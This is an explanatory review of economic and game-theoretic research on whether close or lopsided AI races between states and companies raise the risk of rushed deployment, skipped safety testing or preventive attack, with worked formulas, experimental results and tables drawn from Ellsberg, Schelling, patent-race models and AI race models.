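# Are close or lopsided AI races more prone to crisis?

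## What counts as a close race, a lopsided race and a crisis?

An AI race is a competition in which states or companies try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Most writers on the subject have in mind the United States and China racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Some expect whoever gets there first to hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose their will on every rival. Others think being first won't matter much.

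The lead, or gap, is how far one competitor is ahead of another, in months or measured capability. In a close race, the lead is small enough to change hands soon. A lopsided race has a clear leader whom the trailing side is unlikely to catch by ordinary effort. A crisis here means a tense moment when at least one side seriously considers acting first because waiting looks dangerous.

In a close race, two countries' best AI systems might be one month apart, and the lead might have changed hands three times in a year. Such a race seems dangerous because a laboratory that spends an extra month on safety tests gives up first place, and everyone who works there knows it. But neither government has much reason to think it will soon be at the other's mercy, since the side that is behind today may well be ahead in a few months.

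If the same countries are two years apart, the leader has time for the extra month of tests, or even for six months of them. The trailing side cannot close the gap by working longer hours, and it may believe that after a certain date nothing it does will matter. It might release a system it barely understands, hoping for a lucky breakthrough, or attack the leader's data centres.

The research is also mixed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a formal model in which states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when people played a simplified AI race, those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option.

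### Speed, safety and attack

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "danger", which covers at least three different things in this literature.

Faster racing means that each side commits more money, computing power and talent to arrive sooner. Economists have studied this since the patent-race models of the late 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on that work. A company can go faster without being more reckless if it buys more chips and still runs every test it ran before. Speed and recklessness can even move in opposite directions. The paper reviews a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and stop if it is high.

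Another is taking more risk with safety by skipping tests, loosening safeguards or deploying a system before anyone knows how to control it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a government either pauses, which counts as full safety, or races and accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Real choices come in smaller steps. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives examples in a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Companies sometimes used to hold a finished model back for many months. By 2025, the outside testing they reported lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Brundage concedes that better procedures explain some of the change, but doubts they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

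The last is attacking or sabotaging the rival. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, who writes on deterrence, lists the possible targets: data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the AI models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. The means include missiles, cyberattacks, assassination, and sabotage too subtle for the victim to notice.

A race can be calm on one of these and alarming on another. In the case of the two countries that are two years apart, the leader is in no hurry and tests everything, but the situation is very dangerous because the trailing side has given up on catching up and is secretly planning to cripple the leader's power grid. Two companies a few weeks apart that rush out half-tested products may create a serious safety risk, but neither will use force against the other. Which kind of race is worse therefore depends on the danger being considered.

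Some apparent disputes shrink once it is clear which danger each writer means. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and visible advance to AGI would be safer than a slow and murky one, because governments could misread each other during the slow one. Brundage treats speed itself as the hazard, largely because it pushes developers to cut corners. He also thinks speed makes war more likely, so he and Kreps still partly disagree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) divides the risks into being overtaken, triggering a war, and losing control of AI. Being overtaken is a loss for one side and need not involve a crisis, but it matters here mostly because the fear of it drives the other two risks.

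### What acting first is worth

The first-move incentive is the payoff a side expects from acting now minus the payoff it expects from waiting. Acting may mean deploying an untested system, sabotaging a rival's laboratory or launching an attack. If the difference is negative, the side waits.

The idea is older than AI. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, compared two options open to the United States and the Soviet Union, which he called Strike and Wait. Waiting is a gamble, since the other side may strike in the meantime. Write *N* for the value of a future in which nobody attacks, *S* for the value of striking first, *H* for the value of being hit first, and *q* for the chance that the rival will strike if one waits. Then the first-move incentive is

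$$F = S - [(1-q)N + qH]$$

and striking starts to pay once *q* passes a threshold that Ellsberg called the critical risk:

$$q^{*} = \frac{N - S}{N - H}$$

Suppose a government values peace at 100, striking first at 60 and being hit first at 0. The critical risk is then 40 percent, so the government waits if it puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent and strikes if it puts the chance at 50 percent. If it protects its forces so well that being hit first is worth 50, the critical risk doubles to 80 percent, and it now waits even when it sees a 50 percent chance of attack. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a tense moment.

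In Ellsberg's example, placing exposed, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe looked sensible because it would have slightly increased the punishment for a Soviet attack. But the missiles would have been useful mainly in an American first strike and easy to destroy in a Soviet one, so both governments would have needed less evidence of an impending attack before striking first.

### Fear that feeds on fear

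The probability *q* depends on what the rival fears, which depends in turn on what it thinks its opponent fears. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may fire first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot. The householder may reason the same way, so they can end up in a fight neither wants, each trying to avoid being shot in self-defence.

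An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each side, such that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In Schelling's basic example, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium because a side that attacked would fall from 1 to 0.5. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, even though both sides would be better off with mutual restraint, because a side that held back alone would fall from 0 to −0.5. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each side expects the other to do.

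Schelling's spiral of fear has a caveat that many people leave out when they cite it. He gave each player a known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness or accident, and asked whether the two chances would increase each other. They do not if the players calculate calmly. If each has a 20 percent chance of an irrational attack, both still choose restraint and the risk does not rise. If one player's chance is 80 percent instead, the calm player must strike to forestall an attack, and the other knows this, so both attack. With these payoffs, the players switch abruptly from restraint to attack at 50 percent.

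The gradual spiral appears only when Schelling makes the two men nervous rather than calculating, so that each is more likely to fire by accident when he sees the other tremble. Whether governments in a crisis behave more like the calculating pair or the nervous pair is an open question. The remedy is similar in both cases, because anything that makes a surprise attack less rewarding helps both sides, including the side that gives up the ability to launch one.

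All this concerns preemptive attack, in which one side attacks because it believes its rival is about to. This risk enters the formula as *q*, the chance of being attacked. In a preventive attack, one side expects the balance of power to shift against it and prefers to fight now, which the formula captures as a lower *N*, the value of peace. In the invented example, the value of peace might fall from 100 to 50 because the rival will have superintelligence in eighteen months and will then dictate terms. Striking is still worth 60, so it now beats waiting even if the chance of being attacked is zero. A promise from the rival not to attack this year would not remove the reason to strike.

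Mueller thinks preventive attack is the most important route to war in an AGI race, both for a state that fears being left behind and for one that has AGI and wants to remain the only one. Writers on AI often confuse preventive with preemptive attack. Brundage's "preemptive war" is meant to stop a rival from acquiring AI that would become an intolerable threat later, which makes it preventive. The "preemptive strike" that Arbel and Tokson (2026) imagine in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, against a country on the verge of building a superweapon, is also mostly preventive. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hotlines and well-protected forces can calm the fear of an imminent attack, but they do much less for a government that expects its position to worsen over time.

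### The prize and how easily a lead wins it

The prize in a race is easy to confuse with its decisiveness. The prize is how much more the competitors value winning than losing. Decisiveness is how much a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning.

A race can have an enormous prize but little decisiveness, if luck settles most of the outcome, or a modest prize that almost always goes to whoever is a week ahead. An extra month of lead is worth roughly the prize multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning. If the prize is 100 and the extra month raises the chance from 50 to 55 percent, the month is worth 5. It is also worth 5 if the prize is 10 and the chance rises from 50 to 100 percent, so two very different races can offer the same reward for rushing to gain another month of lead.

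Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races usually carry a higher risk of a disaster that harms every state. The size of the lead can also matter. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the trailing side gives up a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In this model, when the rewards of preeminence are high, whether the rivals can avoid a race depends on the gap between them.

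How much a competitor minds losing also depends on who wins. In this literature, enmity is how bad a competitor thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster that harms both. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), if the competitors are only moderately hostile, the trailing side leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. A long gap alone therefore doesn't explain the desperate gamble in the imagined two-year case.

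Competitors' incentives depend on how large they believe the prize is. Arbel and Tokson argue that the true prize is small because leads are hard to keep. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 while saying little about its methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable system four months later. But Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this has the same incentives as if the winner really did take everything, even if Arbel and Tokson are right.

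### A gap and its direction

A six-month lead describes a race on one day, but the pressure on each side also depends on how the gap is changing. If the gap has been six months for three years and both sides expect it to stay there, the trailing side dislikes its position but loses nothing by waiting another year, and the leader has no deadline either. If the gap was two years last spring and has been shrinking since, the leader can foresee being overtaken and must act soon if it means to use its advantage, while the trailing side has good reason to wait. If the gap is growing, the pressure to act soon falls on the trailing side.

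The size of a lead also depends on whether it is measured in time or in capability. Rendall and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, so that progress speeds up. A constant six-month lead then becomes a growing lead in capability, because each month brings more progress than the last. Arbel and Tokson stress an opposite effect, in which the leader's breakthroughs help everyone else catch up by showing them which research to pursue. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is stronger, because nobody can count AI capability as they count missiles.

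### Who is racing

The competitors may be states, or companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Either can speed up and neglect safety. Companies cannot wage war, so the danger of attack chiefly concerns states, but companies can still harm one another. Mueller allows for the possibility of attacks between AI companies, and Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. Such copying is closer to theft than to war, but a government might not see it as purely commercial.

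Not every state that is behind wants to be first. Mueller points out that China might prefer to let American companies pioneer AI and then make better use of the results, in which case it would gain more from spying on their laboratories than from destroying them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, but they think American talk of a race could push it into one.

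States and companies also race at the same time, and the gap between companies can differ from the gap between states. For example, three American companies may be weeks apart while the United States is a year ahead of its nearest rival. The companies then have the incentives of a close race, including pressure from one another to skip safety tests, while the governments have those of a lopsided race, in which a foreign rival may resort to sabotage.

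## Do rivals race harder when they are close?

Economists who model races mostly answer yes, with exceptions that matter for AI. Effort here means whatever each side spends on arriving sooner.

### A contest between unequal sides

In the simplest model, two sides spend effort on a prize worth *V*, and one side's effort is *k* times as effective as the other's, perhaps because it has better chips or researchers. If the stronger side spends *x* and the weaker side spends *y*, the stronger side wins with probability

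$$p = \frac{kx}{kx + y}$$

Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. Each side keeps spending until one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. For the stronger side this happens when *Vky*/(*kx* + *y*)² = 1, and for the weaker side when *Vkx*/(*kx* + *y*)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if *x* = *y*, so the two sides spend the same amount:

$$x = y = \frac{kV}{(1+k)^2}$$

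With a prize of 100, the results are:

| Advantage (*k*) | Each side spends | Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's expected profit | Weaker side's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 90% | 81 | 1 |

To see why both sides cut back, suppose that *k* is 9 and both still spend 25. One more unit from the weaker side would raise its chance of winning by about a third of a percentage point, a gain worth only about a third of a unit. In an equal contest, the same unit would raise the chance by almost a full point, a gain worth almost a unit. Economists call the weaker side's retreat the discouragement effect. The stronger side cuts back because it is already so likely to win that another unit would also add only about a third of a point to its chance.

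In *The effort effects of prizes in the second half of tournaments*, Lynch (2005) found a similar pattern in Arabian horse races, where jockeys rode the second half faster when their closest competitors were nearer.

But *k* never changes in this model, so nothing either side does today affects who is ahead tomorrow. In a technology race, the follower can take the lead after a good month, and each side chooses its effort partly to change the gap.

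### When a small lead ends the race

In the earliest patent-race models, no firm could pull ahead, because a firm's chance of making a discovery depended on its current research and not on its past research. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues changed this assumption in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983). In their simplest model, a firm's chance of discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. The project is profitable for one firm but loses money if two firms both pursue it to the end. Under these conditions, a head start of a single day makes the second firm give up at once.

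The argument works backwards from later in the race. Research loses money until a firm has enough experience. The firm with the head start will be the first that can break even against a rival that refuses to quit. From then on it will certainly stay in, and the follower, which would still be losing money, will have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything in the meantime. Surprisingly, the follower quits even if luck in discovery makes it almost as likely to win as the leader, because it has no way of becoming the favourite.

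This changes if the follower can leapfrog into the lead. If the research has two stages, a preliminary invention and then a finished design, a lucky follower may complete the preliminary invention first, and the old leader may then quit. Leapfrogging is also possible if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, since a follower can speed up and draw level before the leader reacts.

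Fudenberg and colleagues analyze the case with a delay. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than double the cost. If the firms are level and not too far from the finish, both take two steps. If one is two or more steps behind, it quits, and the leader takes one step per period until it finishes. When the gap is exactly one step, both firms have to be unpredictable, because a rival could exploit any fixed plan.

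In one example, the prize is 100, one step costs 4 and two steps cost 10. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 80 percent of the time to guard against a surprise, and the follower gives up 88 percent of the time. Together they take four steps per period when level, about two on average at this one-step gap, and one at any larger gap. If the delay in learning about the rival shrinks to zero, the firms compete only when they are exactly level.

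*Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers, describes a more gradual decline. In their main model, effort rises as the gap narrows, and the leader works harder than the follower, perhaps because the leader's next success may settle the contest and let it relax, while a success for the follower only brings back an intense fight between equals. Their earlier paper, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), models a race without this uncertainty and finds that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Its speed then depends on its own costs and impatience, and the gap hardly matters.

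Some economists doubt that effort generally peaks when rivals are level. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that keep innovating indefinitely. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead, or when it is behind and its rival might secure one. Effort can therefore peak when the trailing firm is close to giving up, and the firms may be some distance apart by then.

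The follower may also have a different technology to try. In *Two Ways to the Top*, a firm that falls far enough behind switches to a "crazy" method that is unlikely to work but would put it in the lead if it did. Making this method cheaper raises the follower's effort when the gap is large. It also lowers effort when the gap is small, because falling far behind becomes less bad and getting far ahead becomes less profitable.

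### Why a leader may try less than its challengers

In most of the models so far, the prize is worth the same to both sides, but it may be worth less to a firm that already dominates the market. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between the profit a firm can earn with and without investing in research. Suppose an incumbent earns 60 a year from its product, and a better product would earn 100 a year and make the old one worthless. The incumbent would gain 40 a year by inventing it, while a challenger with nothing to sell would gain 100. Jennifer Reinganum showed in the early 1980s that, for this reason, a challenger may invest more than an incumbent when nobody knows when the discovery will come.

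Reinganum's result depends on uncertainty. The challenger may fail for years, and all that time the incumbent collects 60 without inventing anything. If the incumbent were sure that the challenger was about to take that 60, it would be choosing between 100 and nothing, and would have as much at stake as the challenger. It would have more at stake than the challenger if the two would otherwise share the market, because competition would reduce their combined profits, as Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, finds that the incumbent also has more incentive to invest than any outsider if anyone can enter the race and the incumbent can commit to a research budget in advance.

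The best-known evidence for Reinganum comes from the computer disk drive industry. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), the economist Josh Lerner found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, even after allowing for differences in technological opportunity and access to finance. The pattern was weaker where there were many entrants or where firms made drives for their own use, and strategy should matter less in these cases. Igami (2013) studied the same industry from 1981 to 1998 and found that established firms innovated later than newcomers, even though they had a cost advantage and good reason to forestall them. Igami estimates that established firms' reluctance to undercut their own products explains at least 51 percent of the delay.

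Other industries have had determined followers too. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites work by Khanna and by Czarnitzki and Kraft in which firms that were behind tried to catch up. Doraszelski (2003) gives the example of Celera Genomics, which entered the race to sequence the human genome as the underdog and completed a draft in 2000, ahead of the publicly funded Human Genome Project. He points out that in the usual multistage models, the follower would have given way.

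Not all the evidence from industry favours the challenger, however. *Does Winning A Patent Race Lead To More Follow-On Innovation?* (2017) identifies real patent races and finds that winning one led firms to do significantly more follow-on innovation. At least in these races, success did not make firms complacent.

### Races in the laboratory

In industry, it is hard to tell whether a firm works hard because it is behind or whether something else affects both its position and its effort. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning who is ahead and who is behind.

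Daniel Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's model in *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) and found only limited support for it. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Most of the predicted links between effort and the gap did not appear, and widening gaps did not turn the race into a monopoly. Tied players invested more as they approached the finish, but Zizzo suspected that people invest more as they make progress, whatever their rival is doing.

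Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*, ran experimental races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, a small change in conditions can decide whether such a race stays competitive or one side gains lasting dominance. Participants' choices changed much less with conditions than the theory predicts. They invested most when the race was close, but in most versions of the experiment one side still tended to become an entrenched leader. A model in which people make mistakes, and make costly ones less often, fitted this behaviour well without assuming a special desire to beat the rival.

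In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) tested whether level players work harder because they are level or because being level pays badly. They put 86 people into pairs. The player ahead earned 200 points per round and the player behind earned nothing. Level players earned 100 each in one version and nothing in the other, which the researchers called full competition. Players could buy a chance of moving up a step, at a cost that rose from 150 points for a 50 percent chance to 384 for an 80 percent chance. Trailing players also had 30 percentage points added to their chance for free, to represent copying.

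Each game was either long, with a 10 percent chance of ending after every round, or short, with an 80 percent chance. The table gives the approximate chance of success that people paid for in the first round, calculated from the published differences and percentages.

| Game | What level players earn | Level players bought | Trailing players bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 each | 28% | 30% |
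| Long | Nothing | 38% | 24% |
| Short | 100 each | 21% | 26% |
| Short | Nothing | 27% | 15% |

When level players shared the profit, trailing players bought slightly more than level players did. Level players raced much harder than trailing ones only under full competition, when being level earned nothing. This is because, when level players share the profit, moving from behind to level gains 100 points a round, and so does moving from level to ahead. Under full competition, moving from level to ahead gains 200, and catching up gains nothing until the player takes the lead. Trailing players were more discouraged in the short game because, if they caught up, they would probably have no time to get ahead.

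Leaders could not invest in this experiment, so it gives no evidence about whether they relax. In a second experiment with 118 people and 50 rounds, either player could pull further ahead. When players moved from shared profits to full competition, the leading player's average final technology level rose from 11.7 to 13.5 steps. The share of rounds in which the players were level also fell by about ten percentage points, so fierce competition between level rivals tended to produce a leader.

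A more recent test, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), closely follows the stepwise race of Fudenberg and colleagues. In it, 94 people played 470 two-player races to 16 points, and the winner of each race received 20 units of experimental money. In each round, a player chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, which earned that many points and cost 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units. If both players invested any effort, each also gained a point from the other's research. Some pairs started level and others two or four points apart.

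Tied players worked hardest. In the longer races, their effort averaged 1.65, compared with 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. In the shorter races, the averages were 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96, respectively. Players who began with a lead won about 95 percent of the time.

Followers were much slower to give up than theory predicts. At a gap of two points, the follower should in theory quit and the leader should drop to low effort, but 61 percent of followers' choices and 73 percent of leaders' choices were for maximum effort. At four points, followers chose maximum effort 31 percent of the time and quit 53 percent of the time. At five points or more, they nearly always quit. People moved closer to the theoretical choices with practice, so part of the excess effort was probably due to inexperience.

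The extra effort reduced the pairs' earnings. In the longer races, pairs that started level wasted 27 percent of what they could have earned together, compared with 20 percent for pairs that started two points apart and 14 percent for pairs that started four points apart.

Kassab and Xie also found that people invested more after a round in which they had gained from each other's research. They suggest that the free points encouraged people to invest. But a player could receive a free point only by investing, so the result may partly show that people who invested in one round tended to invest in the next.

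### Which of these findings fit AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that evenly matched rivals push hardest when a tie brings them little benefit. A close race should be fast if most customers switch to whichever model is slightly better, or if a government sees little value in a tie and great value in a lead. If several companies can make good profits while evenly matched, closeness alone gives them much less reason to hurry.

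The idea that a follower gives up after falling slightly behind fits AI less well. In the patent models, second place earns nothing, but an AI company that is behind can still sell its systems, and it earns more as they improve. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model an AI race in which each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Even in the equilibrium where the leader sometimes pauses, the follower races at full speed until it catches up. The follower never runs short of money, because development has no direct cost in the model. Real developers have to pay for chips and electricity, so some may well drop out, but probably at a much larger gap than two steps.

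Followers in AI can also copy, as DeepSeek's rapid answer to OpenAI's first reasoning model suggests. Copying has two opposite effects, which the model behind the experiment by Aghion and colleagues makes easy to see. There, each of two level firms chooses a research effort of

$$z_0 = -(\rho + h) + \sqrt{(\rho + h)^2 + 2\Delta\pi_1}$$

where *π*₁ is the leader's profit, *Δ* is the fraction of that profit a firm misses by being merely level, *ρ* is impatience, and *h* is the rate at which a follower catches up by copying for free. Take a profit of 1, with *Δ* at 0.5 and *ρ* at 0.1. Without copying, each level firm's effort is 0.90. If *h* rises to 0.3, it falls to 0.68, because a lead that a rival can soon copy is worth less. A trailing firm's own effort also falls, from 0.68 to 0.54, but with the free copying added, its total rate of catching up rises from 0.68 to 0.84.

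Easy copying should therefore keep AI rivals close while making them somewhat less eager to get ahead. Rivals may be close because leads are hard to keep, which weakens the argument that a close race must be frantic. Developers can respond to copying with secrecy. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very strong rewards for winning can lead firms to hide their intermediate breakthroughs, which slows innovation overall.

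In the model, however, a leader can never be more than one step ahead. If AI systems speed up AI research enough, an early leader may advance faster than followers can copy it. The race would then look more like the stepwise race of Fudenberg and colleagues, in which rivals compete hard while they are level and stop once one is clearly ahead.

Lerner's result probably applies only in limited cases. A company with an older business to protect, such as a search engine that earns money from advertising, may hesitate to replace it with AI. It should hesitate less when several rivals are a few months behind, because they will soon take the old profits anyway. Governments have even less reason to hesitate, since a country that already has the best AI loses no sales by building something better.

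The laboratory findings on quitting need the most caution. Kassab and Xie's players earned about 29 Canadian dollars on average and lost nothing further by giving up, whereas a government that expects to lose its independence if defeated may keep going at a gap where the players would have stopped. The players also saw the exact score and their rival's past choices before every decision. AI developers, by contrast, often keep their best systems private for a time, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond. A leader that cannot see how close its rival is may therefore keep racing hard when it could safely slow down.

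## Who takes more risks with safety, close rivals or the one left behind?

A developer that fears losing can spend more or take less care. Skipping a month of safety tests saves a month and costs no money, so even a side that can't get more chips or researchers can speed up this way. Two formal models differ on when this is most dangerous. In one, a disaster is most likely when the rivals are level, while in the other it can be most likely when one side has fallen behind but still has some chance of winning.

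### A small lead leaves little room for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 percent chance of causing one. The losers' precautions make no difference because their systems are never used.

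A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the trailing team can win only by going just below *s* − *D*. Winning like that is worth about *s* − *D* to it, since that is the chance that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The trailing team is indifferent when

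$$s - D = (1-e)s, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{D}{e}$$

If the leader were more careful than this, the trailing team would undercut it and win. If the leader were less careful, it would be taking a risk it didn't need to take. It therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1, and the chance of disaster is whatever remains:

| Lead (*D*) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
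|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A longer lead makes the race safer because the trailing team would have to give up so much safety to win that it would rather lose. Evenly matched teams keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other until neither takes any precautions.

Even in this model, the trailing team is more reckless than the leader. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 only because its rival would accept 0.1 to win, a level that carries a 90 percent chance of disaster. The trailing team never deploys anything, so its recklessness does harm only by pushing the leader to lower its own safety level.

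The prediction that disaster is certain between evenly matched teams depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. If luck also mattered, cutting safety slightly would raise a team's chance of winning only slightly, and evenly matched teams would probably keep some precautions.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk before anyone knows who will be ahead, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners. If *n* teams know one another's capabilities and *μ* is no larger than *e*, the average chance of disaster is

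$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$$

With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, this is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Extra teams are dangerous because they tend to narrow the gap between the best team and the second best. With *n* teams, the average gap is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five.

The teams would all gain if they agreed to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives each team's expected payoff, which is proportional to the winner's average safety. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the payoff is three quarters of that safety level. If *μ* is also 0.5, the winner's average safety is only a third, so each team can expect 0.25, compared with 0.75 under complete safety.

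Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak. In the first row of the table, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. The stronger team still wins, so a serious risk arises only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind, however strong the two are. When capability matters little and enmity is modest, as in the second row, making both capabilities public is safer than each team knowing only its own, though it is safest if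 neither team knows either capability.

Private knowledge also changes the effect of adding teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 1, the risk rises from 56 percent with two teams to 72 percent with five. With *μ* at 6, it falls from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent, because five teams are very unlikely to all be weak.

These results don't make secrecy a good policy in general. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Trust lowers enmity, and lower enmity always reduces the risk in their model.

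### When the side behind deploys anyway

Stafford and colleagues give the trailing side a real chance to win. In their model, two states try to master a dangerous technology, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state can wait or deploy. If it deploys, it can use the most capable version its knowledge allows (full implementation). At level 2, it can instead use a less capable version that it understands better (partial implementation). At the end of each period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win at once without risk, so waiting has a value that it lacks in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

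Stafford and colleagues illustrate the choice between performance and safety with a decision by President Eisenhower. He authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, even if they couldn't reach him. This made a fast defence more likely, but Eisenhower knew it also raised the risk of an unintended nuclear war.

An attempt to deploy below level 3 can succeed, cause a disaster for both states, or achieve nothing, and then the race continues. A disaster is worth −1 to each state, winning is worth 0, and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

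Stafford and colleagues compare a gap, where the leader is at level 2 and the trailing state at level 1, with a tie at level 2. The result depends on enmity and on how well the trailing state's technology performs. They define performance as 1 − *σ*₁, the chance that an attempt with level-1 capability ends the race, whether through victory or through disaster. Write *δ*₀ for the chance that a full implementation causes a disaster and *δ*₁ for the smaller chance with a partial one. Their Proposition 2 then has three cases:

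| Enmity times performance | Which race is riskier |
|---|---|
| *e*(1 − *σ*₁) is at most 2*δ*₁ | Neither, because both states wait until one has mastered the technology |
| *e*(1 − *σ*₁) is above 2*δ*₁ but no higher than a threshold *τ* | The tie |
| *e*(1 − *σ*₁) is above *τ* | The gap |

The proposition applies when *δ*₁ is low, *δ*₀ is in a middle range, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. The threshold *τ* lies between 2*δ*₁ and 1 − *σ*₂ − *δ*₀ + *δ*₁, where *σ*₂ is the chance that an attempt with level-2 capability achieves nothing. In the paper's main example, *δ*₀ is 0.11, *δ*₁ is 0.01 and *σ*₂ is 0.75, so *τ* lies between 0.02 and 0.15.

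The two boundaries are fairly easy to explain when knowledge grows slowly. If two tied states both wait, each is equally likely to master the technology first, so each expects to lose *e*/2. If one instead keeps trying the partial version, it will win unless it causes a disaster first, which has probability *δ*₁/(1 − *σ*₁). Waiting is at least as good if *e*/2 is no larger than this probability, which gives the first row of the table.

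The threshold *τ* comes from the trailing state's choice. Suppose it expects to lose if it holds back. An attempt ends the race with probability 1 − *σ*₁ and so spares it a loss of *e*, but with probability *δ*₀ the attempt causes a disaster that costs 1. Trying therefore pays roughly when

$$e(1-\sigma_1) > \delta_0$$

In the paper's illustration, this puts the threshold near 0.11.

Suppose performance is 0.14. A rushed attempt by the trailing state then has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the state catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, with a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster. Solving the model with the illustration's other values, including a 1 percent chance per period of moving up a level, gives these chances that the race eventually ends in disaster:

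| Enmity | Enmity times performance | What the trailing state does | Risk with a gap | Risk with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.014 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.16 | 0.022 | Waits | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.070 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.126 | Deploys | 40.7% | 6.8% |

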